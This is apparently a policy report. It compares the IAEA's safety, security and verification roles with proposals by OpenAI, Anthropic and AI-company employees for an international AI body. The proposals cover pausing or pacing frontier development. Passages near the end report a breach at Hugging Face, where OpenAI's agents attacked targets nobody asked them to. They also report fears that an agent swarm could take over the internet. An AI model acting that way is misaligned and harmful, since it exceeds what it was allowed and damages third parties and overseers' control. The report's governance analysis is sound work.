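# How proposals for an international AI agency divide safety, security and verification functions

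## What the IAEA does and what safety, security and verification mean for AI

Since 2023, leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, the UN Secretary-General and academics have proposed an international agency, backed by many states, to oversee the most capable AI systems. Many of their proposals are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, helps states protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its legal powers and budget differ a good deal across these three jobs.

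*Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) traces the agency to “Atoms for Peace”, a speech that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly in 1953. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in July 1957; the full text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Under Article II, the agency is to “accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy” to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, “so far as it is able”, that its help serves no military purpose. So the IAEA has been both a promoter of nuclear technology and a watchdog from the beginning. It now has 180 member states and about 2,500 staff. Each member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every year, while a smaller Board of Governors runs the agency's work and appoints its Director General.

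### Standards and advice

Article III.A.6 of the Statute authorises the agency to set “standards of safety for protection of health” and for minimising the risk to lives and property. The agency has to apply these standards to its own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. According to the IAEA, a government that accepts technical assistance therefore signs an agreement to follow the standards in the assisted work. The standards apply to other operations only if a state, or a group of states with an arrangement among themselves, asks for them.

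For everyone else the standards are advice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, describes them in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* as “not binding on states” and adds that different countries use them in different ways. The IAEA intends the standards mainly for national regulators and publishes them in three tiers: Safety Fundamentals set out the objective and principles, Safety Requirements state what an operator or government must do to protect people and the environment, and Safety Guides recommend ways of doing it. A Safety Requirement generally becomes legally binding when a national regulator chooses to adopt it.

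Some nuclear safety law is binding, but it is set out in separate treaties. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and the IAEA describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on the safety of nuclear installations. Two earlier conventions date from 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. One requires its parties to notify potentially affected states of an accident, and the other covers emergency assistance.

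Nuclear security is a separate field from nuclear safety. Safety work is mostly about accidents, whereas the IAEA's guidance defines nuclear security in terms of “criminal or intentional unauthorized acts”, such as stealing plutonium or sabotaging a reactor. The agency's Statute does not mention nuclear security, and uses the word “security” only in the title of the UN Security Council and in the phrase “international peace and security”. The nearest provision is Article IX.H, which makes the agency responsible for protecting nuclear material in its own possession against theft, sabotage and “forcible seizure”. The article does not cover a state's own stocks.

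The IAEA's security work developed later, from treaties, resolutions and requests from governments. Nilsson, who directed the agency's Office of Nuclear Security from 2002 to 2011, gives the history in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025). In the early 1970s, each state was solely responsible for guarding its own nuclear sites. A 1979 convention then obliged its parties to protect nuclear material during international transport, and a 2005 amendment extended the duty to domestic material and facilities. By April 2025 the convention had 165 parties and the amendment 137. Parties to the amendment must set up laws and a competent authority, but the licence holder has the prime responsibility for protecting a particular plant. The IAEA has also issued 48 voluntary guidance documents on security since 2006.

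None of this gives the agency a right to inspect a country's security measures. The General Conference's 2024 resolution, IAEA's *Nuclear Security* (2024), states that the “responsibility for nuclear security within a State rests entirely with that State”. The agency helps when a government asks. IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) records that in the year to June 2025 the agency completed nine advisory missions, in which experts review a country's security arrangements, and helped 13 countries draft security laws and regulations.

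### Safeguards

Safeguards are the IAEA's system for verifying that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. AI companies use the word differently, for the protections they build into their models. Under Article III.A.5 of the Statute, the agency is to make sure that nuclear material and equipment it supplies or supervises are “not used in such a way as to further any military purpose”. It may also apply safeguards to any of a state's other nuclear activities “at the request of a State”.

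On its own, that would make safeguards about as voluntary as the safety standards, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges its parties without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Once a state has done so, the agency has the authority and the legal obligation to apply safeguards there. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have no such duty, though they have accepted safeguards on some civilian sites. By the IAEA's count, safeguards agreements were in force with 191 states in mid-2025, and 144 of those states also had an additional protocol, which entitles inspectors to more information and wider access.

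A state under safeguards declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration. Article XII of the Statute provides for access “at all times to all places and data” and to people whose work involves the material, but in practice inspectors may see only what each agreement allows. Officials of the host state may accompany them but may not delay or impede them, and IAEA staff may not disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. In projects that the agency assists, Article XII also requires inspectors to check the health and safety measures, so the Statute does not fully separate safety from verification.

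The IAEA's verification work is far larger in volume than any of its advisory work. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000, in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), and inspectors supplemented their visits with cameras, seals, samples and satellite images.

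If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off its assistance, ask for the return of materials it provided, and suspend the membership rights of a persistent violator. The Security Council or individual governments must decide on anything stronger, as they have had to in the disputes over Iran and Syria.

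Nilsson sees a “fundamental difference” between the agency's role in non-proliferation, where it verifies under agreements, and its role in security, where it provides services on request. She also points out that non-proliferation deals with what states might do with their own material, while security deals with criminals and terrorists who might get hold of it.

### Budget and staff

The agency's regular budget gives verification about four times as much money as safety and security combined. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the operational part of that budget, which members fund almost entirely through assessed dues, at €436.1 million for 2026. Nuclear verification gets €171.4 million, or 39%. Safety and security share a single programme, which gets €42.8 million, or about 10%. About €30.4 million of the programme's money goes to emergency response and the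 safety of plants, radiation sources, transport and waste, and only €7.3 million goes to nuclear security. The rest covers the programme's management and shared services.

The regular budget understates the agency's security work, because most of the money for it comes from elsewhere. For 2026 the agency planned to seek €43.0 million in extrabudgetary contributions for nuclear security, nearly six times what the regular budget provides. How much of the plan it can carry out therefore depends largely on what individual donors give. Safety also draws on the technical cooperation programme, which supports projects in member states and was to add €34.1 million. Verification had a funding gap of €40.2 million, but its regular budget was much larger.

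The IAEA also promotes nuclear technology, a role that is easy to overlook in the debate about AI. It allocates a combined €96.3 million of its regular budget to nuclear power, nuclear science, and the use of nuclear techniques in fields such as medicine and farming, more than twice as much as it allocates to safety and security.

Staff costs take up 74% of the operational budget. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) put the number of inspectors at about 800, which would be roughly a third of the agency's staff.

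The IAEA is short of money. Member states held the 2026 budget at the 2025 figure in euros and dropped a planned 3.8% adjustment for inflation. The draft budget for 2027 did the same, and G-77 and China (2026), speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, objected that this amounted to another 3.8% reduction. Late payment is a more immediate problem. Carlson and Tilemann write that the United States and China together account for 45% of the annual budget and that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026 Director General Rafael Grossi reported that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon.

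### The AI counterparts

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called model weights. The developer sets them through training, in which computers run the model on vast amounts of text or other data, measure how far its output is from what the developer wants, and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights. The trained weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training or getting the developer's permission. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

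Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted either in chips or in arithmetic operations. A “compute cap” on training limits the number of operations that may be used to train a model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable the next. Training such a model generally takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in large data centres.

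For AI, the safety function means setting standards for models and testing whether a model could cause serious harm through misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend), accident or misuse. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. For example, an evaluation can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask the model the questions an attacker would need answered, including practical ones such as what to do when an experiment fails. Specialists then judge whether the answers are correct and whether they go beyond what a search engine would find. The testers need access to the model and people who know the biology, and someone has to decide beforehand what result would be too dangerous.

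The security function protects model weights, research secrets and computing systems against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, for example by stopping a spy from copying the weights. It depends on who can read the files, whether an employee could carry them out or an intruder could send them over the network, and how quickly anyone would notice, and hardly at all on how the model behaves.

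Verification means checking that states or companies keep to agreed limits, using evidence that does not rest on their word. Suppose several governments have agreed on a compute cap, and one declares that a data centre has only been running existing models for customers. An inspector would want to know how many chips the building holds and whether their activity fits the declaration or looks more like a forbidden training run. The inspector can start by asking the operator but, because the operator is under suspicion, also needs records or measurements that would have been hard for the operator to falsify.

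Success in one of these jobs is little evidence of success in the others. A company may test a model carefully and still have its weights stolen. A data centre that is well defended against intruders can still run training that its government has promised to forbid, and the defences may make that training harder for outsiders to detect. A training run that stays under every agreed limit may still produce a model that gives competent advice on pathogens.

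"Safety" and "security" do not mean exactly the same thing in the nuclear and AI fields. A nuclear specialist would class a terrorist attack as a security matter because it is deliberate. This report classes testing whether a model would assist such an attack as safety, because the test examines the model. The adversaries also differ, since Nilsson describes nuclear security as directed at criminals and terrorists, while a spy who copies model weights may well be working for a government.

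People who call for an “IAEA for AI” have used the phrase for all three jobs, and they seldom say which one they mean. It could mean an office that tests models and publishes voluntary standards, a team of advisers who visit a laboratory at its government's invitation, or inspectors with a treaty right to enter a data centre. The IAEA is best known for its safeguards, as Carlson and Tilemann observe, so a listener is likely to picture inspectors even when the speaker means only a testing body.

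## OpenAI's calls for an international agency, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has repeatedly called for an international AI body since 2023, but it has changed the proposed design almost every time. In May 2023 it wanted one authority to handle safety, security and verification. By September 2026 it was proposing technical standards that each government could adopt or ignore. In between, OpenAI dropped inspection and security from the international part of its plan and assigned most of that work to American law.

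### The authority of May 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set out OpenAI's original proposal for an international agency in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that “we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA” for projects to build superintelligence. They used that word to mean AI far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

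This authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether a project complied with safety standards. It could also “place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security”. Restrictions on “levels of security” presumably means that the authority could require a minimum level of protection against theft and intrusion. Altman and his co-founders wrote nothing more about security and did not mention model weights.

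The authority OpenAI proposed would have been stronger on safety and security than the IAEA, which mostly advises in both areas. It would have had compulsory powers over individual companies.

The authority would check by tracking compute and energy use, which the three authors thought “could go a long way” towards making the idea workable. Tracking both would give it some chance of finding the projects big enough to fall under its rules. It would still have to inspect developers from the inside to learn what a model could do or how well the developer protected it.

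The same post suggested that the leading projects could agree, “with the backing power of a new organization”, to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain amount each year. Alternatively, major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join. OpenAI's earlier post *Planning for AGI and beyond* had suggested that the most advanced efforts might at some point limit growth in the compute used for new models. A limit on compute would be easier to check, because inspectors can at least try to count chips, whereas capability has no agreed unit and can rise without extra compute when training methods improve.

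Altman and his co-founders did not name the agency's members, explain where it would get its power over a company in an unwilling country, or describe a penalty. They suggested that companies start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries then put those parts into effect. They said the agency should concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. They also said developers below the threshold should be free of “burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits”, which clearly implied that developers above it would face them.

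### Looser models in 2024 and 2025

By July 2024 Altman was treating the IAEA as one possible model among several. Axios (2024) reported that he wanted a “U.S.-led global coalition” so that a democratic vision for AI would prevail over an authoritarian one. In a Washington Post op-ed he offered two other models, neither of which involves inspectors entering a company. The first would link the government AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were building to study and test AI models. It would also include an investment fund to help expand computing capacity in countries that committed to democratic rules for AI. The second was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that the US government established in 1998 to coordinate the internet's naming system.

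The op-ed already contained most of what OpenAI would propose in 2026, including American leadership, a network of existing institutes and a material reward for countries that join. Altman also wrote that the United States would have to keep talking to China.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) described two possible futures and did not call for an international agency in either. If AI turned out to be a fairly normal technology, ordinary public policy would be enough. If superintelligence arrived at a speed society had never seen, OpenAI would probably have to coordinate with several governments and their agencies, including the safety institutes, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. The company also raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems able to improve themselves. It wanted safety research to inform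 that decision but did not suggest who would make it.

### February to June 2026

Altman repeated the comparison with the IAEA on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), he said that the world “may need something like the IAEA” to coordinate AI internationally, and that such a body should be able to react quickly when conditions change. Press reports of the speech mention no other tasks for it. His wording was more tentative than the “likely to eventually need” of 2023, even though he now thought early forms of superintelligence could be only a couple of years away. His main theme was the wide distribution of AI, and Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports his warning that centralising the technology in one company or country “could lead to ruin”.

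Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told journalists on 13 May that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. He spoke hours before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. One way to build the body would be to connect other countries' safety institutes with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

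Lehane also used the IAEA as his model, describing it as an agency that includes China and sets global safety standards to prevent the spread of weapons. This conflates two of the agency's functions, because the IAEA works against proliferation through safeguards, not safety standards. A network of testing institutes could plausibly write standards, but CAISI and its counterparts would need new legal powers to inspect anyone abroad. Lehane did want the most advanced models to be tested in a classified setting, but he wanted the American government to require those tests.

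The US government was far from certain to agree to lead such a body. White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject global governance of AI, and the administration was preparing an executive order that favoured voluntary review of models before release.

OpenAI published two texts in early June that take somewhat different positions. Its public policy agenda of 3 June (OpenAI, 2026) listed "international governance bodies" among the "more ambitious ideas" for policymakers to begin considering. These bodies would help countries coordinate on risks, protective measures and security incidents. For the present, the company asked that the United States play a leading role in setting common international standards and that federal law require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models.

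Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a much larger role for the international body. They wrote that there should “ultimately” be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals should be to let the world “take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed”, so that safety work and society's defences could keep pace.

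This revives the idea behind the yearly growth limit of 2023, but without the powers that came with it. Altman and Pachocki proposed no inspections, audits or tracking of compute, and they did not mention protecting weights. They also did not say who would belong, who would decide that a slowdown was needed or what would happen to a company that carried on regardless. They did acknowledge that the incentives of commercial and national competition are “hard to escape”. A laboratory that slows down while a rival secretly continues falls behind, so each has reason to want proof that the others have slowed down too. In the same text, they set OpenAI the goal of building an automated AI researcher and expected that AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

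### The forum of July 2026

Altman's next version of the proposal was a forum. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that he suggested it at a lunch with leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies on 17 June, and that Lehane afterwards spoke of a space for “the different democratic countries”. That description does not fit China, which had been a prospective member in May.

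Altman proposed a US-led forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set accepted standards and supply “expert and impartial analysis” of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Countries and companies that “participate and follow the rules” would get access to the technology. Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part. Altman cited the IAEA again, now alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

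Access to the technology was the new element. This resembles the IAEA's practice of tying technical assistance to its safety standards, but on a larger scale. A Commerce Department order in June had just shown how valuable access might be by restricting foreign access to two models made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

The threat of losing access to American models might well persuade a country or business that depends on them, but it would have little force against OpenAI, which makes its own, or against a Chinese developer that does the same. Altman nevertheless wrote that the forum could “serve as a governance mechanism over the labs” and guard against commercial pressure towards “unsafe racing”. The forum would need some other power to do that, and the published quotations from the op-ed contain no mention of one. It would also have to check whether members were following the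 rules before it could exclude any for breaking them.

OpenAI's domestic programme includes some of the powers missing from Altman's forum. Two weeks later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, quoted Altman's proposal and called national legislation “critical” to the forum. The federal government would lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with CAISI as its technical base, and companies would have to meet requirements that included independent audits and “strong security standards”. OpenAI had wanted an international authority to hold these powers in 2023, but it now wanted American law to supply them and the forum to build on that law.

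### The two September posts

Pressure on OpenAI grew over the summer. In July its models were involved, during testing, in a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Lehane wrote again on 9 September and brought back the option of stopping development. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would press countries to adopt compatible ways of measuring capabilities, handling risk, keeping people in control and deciding “when and how development should slow or stop”.

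Lehane argued that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that the United States needed mandatory rules for the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. He included independent verification and stronger cybersecurity in this national part of his plan. Voluntary industry standards would complement the law. Six days later, OpenAI said it was working on a joint standards body with other leading AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The international part of the plan was the least definite. Lehane wanted governments to establish “shared safety bars” for slowing or stopping work, but he proposed no organisation to apply them and no way for one country to check another. Until such rules exist, each company decides for itself whether to stop. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop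 work on systems it could not make safe enough, as its internal framework requires.

On 21 September OpenAI set out its international plan at greater length in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described the plan as a coalition. OpenAI's heading for the central proposal was “A mechanism that facilitates complementary national and international frontier standards”, which is very different from an agency. The company argued that the United States should lead because its AI industry is at the technical frontier. eNCA's *OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards* (2026) quotes its claim that “Leading now will determine whether the United States shapes the global AI framework”. The alternative, according to OpenAI, was to watch a fragmented system form.

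The mechanism would build on existing safety institutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists those of Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and Britain. CAISI and national industry bodies would handle the setting of standards. The standards could cover three areas:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), OpenAI's term for AI that takes on more of the work of developing its successors, and how much research AI already does by itself inside a company;
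- how people should oversee automated research, including which processes should trigger immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

An OpenAI official told Curi that the incident standards should cover both pre-release tests and real-world events (*Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, 2026).

All three areas belong mainly to the safety function. eNCA summarises the aim as “safety and security standards”, but none of the areas concerns the protection of weights against theft. They do not amount to verification either, because a common definition of an incident helps only if the company reports the incident, and outsiders can hardly observe the extent of automated research inside a laboratory without access. The measurements could still be useful to a future agreement on slowing down, because governments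 would first have to agree on what they were slowing, though someone would then have to check that the figures were true.

This time OpenAI said explicitly that the standards “would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models”, and that national governments would “decide whether and how to incorporate these standards” into their law. In 2023 the company had rejected licences and audits for developers below a capability threshold, but the new international standards would impose no licence on any developer, including those at the frontier.

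The list of institutes omits China, perhaps only because it started from an existing network, and OpenAI did not rule China out. Curi reports that the Trump administration was meanwhile discussing a separate arrangement in which the United States and China would notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. But the Gizmodo article *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust Washington to define global standards. Lehane's suggestion in May had at least offered China membership.

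### The enforcement objection

Critics raised the problem of enforcement as soon as the forum appeared. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, advised G7 leaders to accept the companies' offer provided that government and civil society had a place in the standards process and the results were enforceable. SiliconANGLE noted that inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but companies train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into, so it is hard to tell whether a laboratory is following the rules or secretly racing ahead.

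These are separate complaints, and OpenAI has a better answer to the one from Brookings. Its posts of July and September leave enforcement to national governments. OpenAI cites aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards without giving up their authority. If Congress passed the law that Lehane wants, American laboratories would face binding requirements whatever powers the international body had, and most of OpenAI's closest rivals are American.

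The answer depends on governments that have not yet acted. Lehane was still urging Congress to pass a law in September, and Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risks as a "hoax". Under OpenAI's plan, a country could also help write the standards and then decline to adopt them. Mandatory American rules would not bind that country, and they might make American companies less willing to slow down while competitors elsewhere could continue.

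OpenAI's 2026 international proposals offer no comparable answer to the difficulty of seeing inside data centres. In 2023 the company offered at least the beginning of an answer by proposing inspection combined with tracking compute and energy. It has since acknowledged that pacing needs some form of monitoring. Its later blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, called for government measures to “facilitate monitoring and coordination” and promised concrete proposals on pacing “soon”.

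The table shows which tasks OpenAI assigned to the international body in each of its main statements. "National" marks a task that the company assigned to American law in the same statement.

| Statement | Safety | Security | Verification | Slowing development | Members | Who could compel a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, OpenAI | Tests against safety standards | Control over “levels of security” | Inspections, audits, tracking of compute and energy | Possible yearly limit on capability growth | Not stated | The international authority |
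| 19 February 2026, Altman in New Delhi | Coordination only | None | None | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| 13 May 2026, Lehane's briefing | Global standards; compulsory tests are national | None | None | None | United States as leader, China, others | US government, for tests |
| 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | Shared standards | None | None | Yes, “when needed” | Not stated | Not stated |
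| 1 July 2026, Altman's forum | Standards and impartial analysis | None | None | None, though it should discourage racing | Countries and companies that follow the rules | Not stated; the forum could withhold access |
| 9 September 2026, Lehane | Compatible ways to measure capability and manage risk | National | National | Shared criteria for slowing or stopping | Not stated | National governments |
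| 21 September 2026, OpenAI | Optional standards on measurement, oversight and incidents | None | None | None | CAISI and the institutes of ten other countries | National governments that adopt the standards |

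## What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AI company employees have asked for

OpenAI asked for less and less from an international body between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic's requests grew within a few months of 2026, from more disclosure to legal limits on the speed of AI development, but it has not proposed an international agency. Nearly all the compulsory powers it wants would go to national governments, and its international plans consist of a coalition of democracies and coordination with China.

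### The option to pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report by Marina Favaro, its head of internal research, and Jack Clark, its head of policy (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). The report is about recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines more narrowly than OpenAI does, as the point where an AI system is “capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor”. Anthropic thought AI had not reached that point but might within two years, and that people could then lose control of the systems.

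According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic wanted the world to “have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development” so that society and safety research could catch up. It was asking companies and governments to prepare the means of stopping and decide later whether to use them. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) adds that they would be used if advanced systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks.

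Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be a good thing, but insisted that it be coordinated and verifiable. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. OpenAI's similar call four days later did not ask for verification.

The report left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. No one can measure "faster than society can manage", so companies that accepted the principle could still disagree for months about whether a pause was due. When a pause ends matters just as much, because a company that has fallen behind gains from a long pause and the leader gains from a short one. If the companies decide, each has money at stake, while a government can decide only for the companies under its own law. Anthropic planned to discuss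 such questions with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies over the following months.

Anthropic compared the problem to nuclear arms control, in which rival states accept limits because each can check that the other is keeping to them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described Anthropic's report as a call for “a viable multilateral regime of AI arms control”. That phrase fairly describes what a verifiable pause would need if it included China, but it goes beyond what Anthropic proposed, since the company named no treaty, inspectorate or penalty.

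A pause agreed among companies may also violate competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that American antitrust law might prevent the kind of agreement Anthropic had in mind. Governments may therefore have to take part from the start, even if every company is willing.

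Some readers doubted Anthropic's motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that, days before the report appeared, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing alone proves little. A company about to go public might want to look responsible, but investors do not usually welcome a promise to stop work on its main product.

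### Aviation as the model

Six days after the report, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to adopt binding rules in the meantime rather than a pause. Anthropic had until then campaigned mainly for transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, which oblige developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, but Amodei now thought the risks were definite enough to justify more than disclosure. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

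Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wanted the blocking power limited to these four dangers and protected against political favouritism.

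Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. According to the company's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework would also require developers to publish regular reports on their overall level of risk and engage at least one independent evaluator. Federal law would override state law only on the safety functions it covered.

All of this belongs to the safety function at national level, and it is stronger than anything the IAEA can do about a nuclear plant. Amodei gave the security function to the companies. They would need "strong security standards that protect their model weights", regularly have outsiders try to break in, and work with the government against major attackers. He gave foreign and international bodies no role in security.

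However, a check before release could come too late. An aircraft endangers nobody until it flies, but the danger in *When AI Builds Itself* comes from a model that a company uses for its own research, possibly long before any customer sees it. Testing would show that a model could automate research, but the power to block release would not stop the company from using it internally. Amodei returned to this problem in November.

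Amodei also expected the aviation model to become inadequate, perhaps soon. The most powerful systems might come to resemble “weaponizable nuclear materials” more than aircraft, and threaten humanity as a whole. “More aggressive regulatory measures” might then be necessary. He did not say what these would be or what evidence would show they were needed, and he thought it a mistake to get ahead of the dangers by designing them now. This is the closest the essay comes to the idea of an IAEA for AI. He used the nuclear comparison to describe a later stage of the technology, while Altman had been using it since 2023 to describe an institution.

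### The coalition of democracies

The international part of the June essay is about power as much as safety. Amodei believes a nation with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind could be like a modern army facing medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a coalition that steadily increases the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion.

Members of the coalition would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies face compatible standards and regulators learn from one another how to measure the dangers. Their police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against misuse. Their military cooperation would include sharing intelligence and jointly producing cyberdefences and AI-powered drones. Members would have to reject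 AI-powered repression at home. Each state would keep “full authority over its own affairs”, so the coalition could not inspect a member or overrule its regulator.

Amodei's plan, like the forum that Altman proposed three weeks later, would reward governments for accepting shared rules. Amodei would mainly offer access to chips, while Altman would offer access to models. Chips are the stronger inducement for a country that wants to build its own AI, and denying them also constrains a rival developer.

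The coalition is weaker as a means of controlling global risks. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a biological weapon designed with the help of AI would threaten people whatever their government's allegiance, and that global risks need governance “that is global in reach”. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, but the institute says he treats universal membership as a distant hope rather than a design principle.

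The objection applies most strongly to the most important developers outside the coalition. Anthropic has argued that Chinese laboratories are “not far behind” on model intelligence, though democracies hold a substantial lead in compute. Shared rules among democracies would cover the leading American companies but not those laboratories. The coalition would instead restrict the laboratories' supply of chips, which might slow them down but wouldn't let anyone outside them see how they test their models.

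### The employees' letter

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools that would make it possible to “deliberately pace” automated AI development.

The employees' request is narrower than an agency, and more practical in that they wanted governments to have working tools before they needed them. Anthropic had argued for an option in June on the same grounds. Any such tool would have to let one side find out how fast another side's automated research was moving, or a promise to slow down would again rest on trust. Most of the letter's request therefore falls within the verification function, at the international level and with Washington as its sponsor.

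### The September plan

Amodei gave his next essay, published on 12 September, the same title as the letter. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that Anthropic employees had warned in the preceding week that AI's current course could lead to human extinction. Puel also reports that Amodei's view had changed greatly since January, when he thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on without limit.

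In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

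He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

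His plan has one part for companies, one for democracies and one for the world:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
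- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, “to the extent this is possible”, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments and help assess whether its models and training processes are sound. Amodei called their access “the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments”. Evaluators inside a company can see which model is helping with which research, which counting chips would not reveal. But the arrangement also means more people know the company's secrets, and it works only where the company or its government lets the evaluators in. It is hard to imagine the Chinese government admitting a team from METR to a Chinese laboratory, or the US government admitting a Chinese team to Anthropic. Amodei's method for verifying companies' commitments therefore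 does not extend easily to the global part of his plan, for which he named no method.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) sets out the argument that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because a longer delay would let those projects pull ahead. Amodei wrote that they would then “be in a position to militarily dominate democracies”. On this reasoning, export controls on chips allow more time for safety work by lengthening the American lead.

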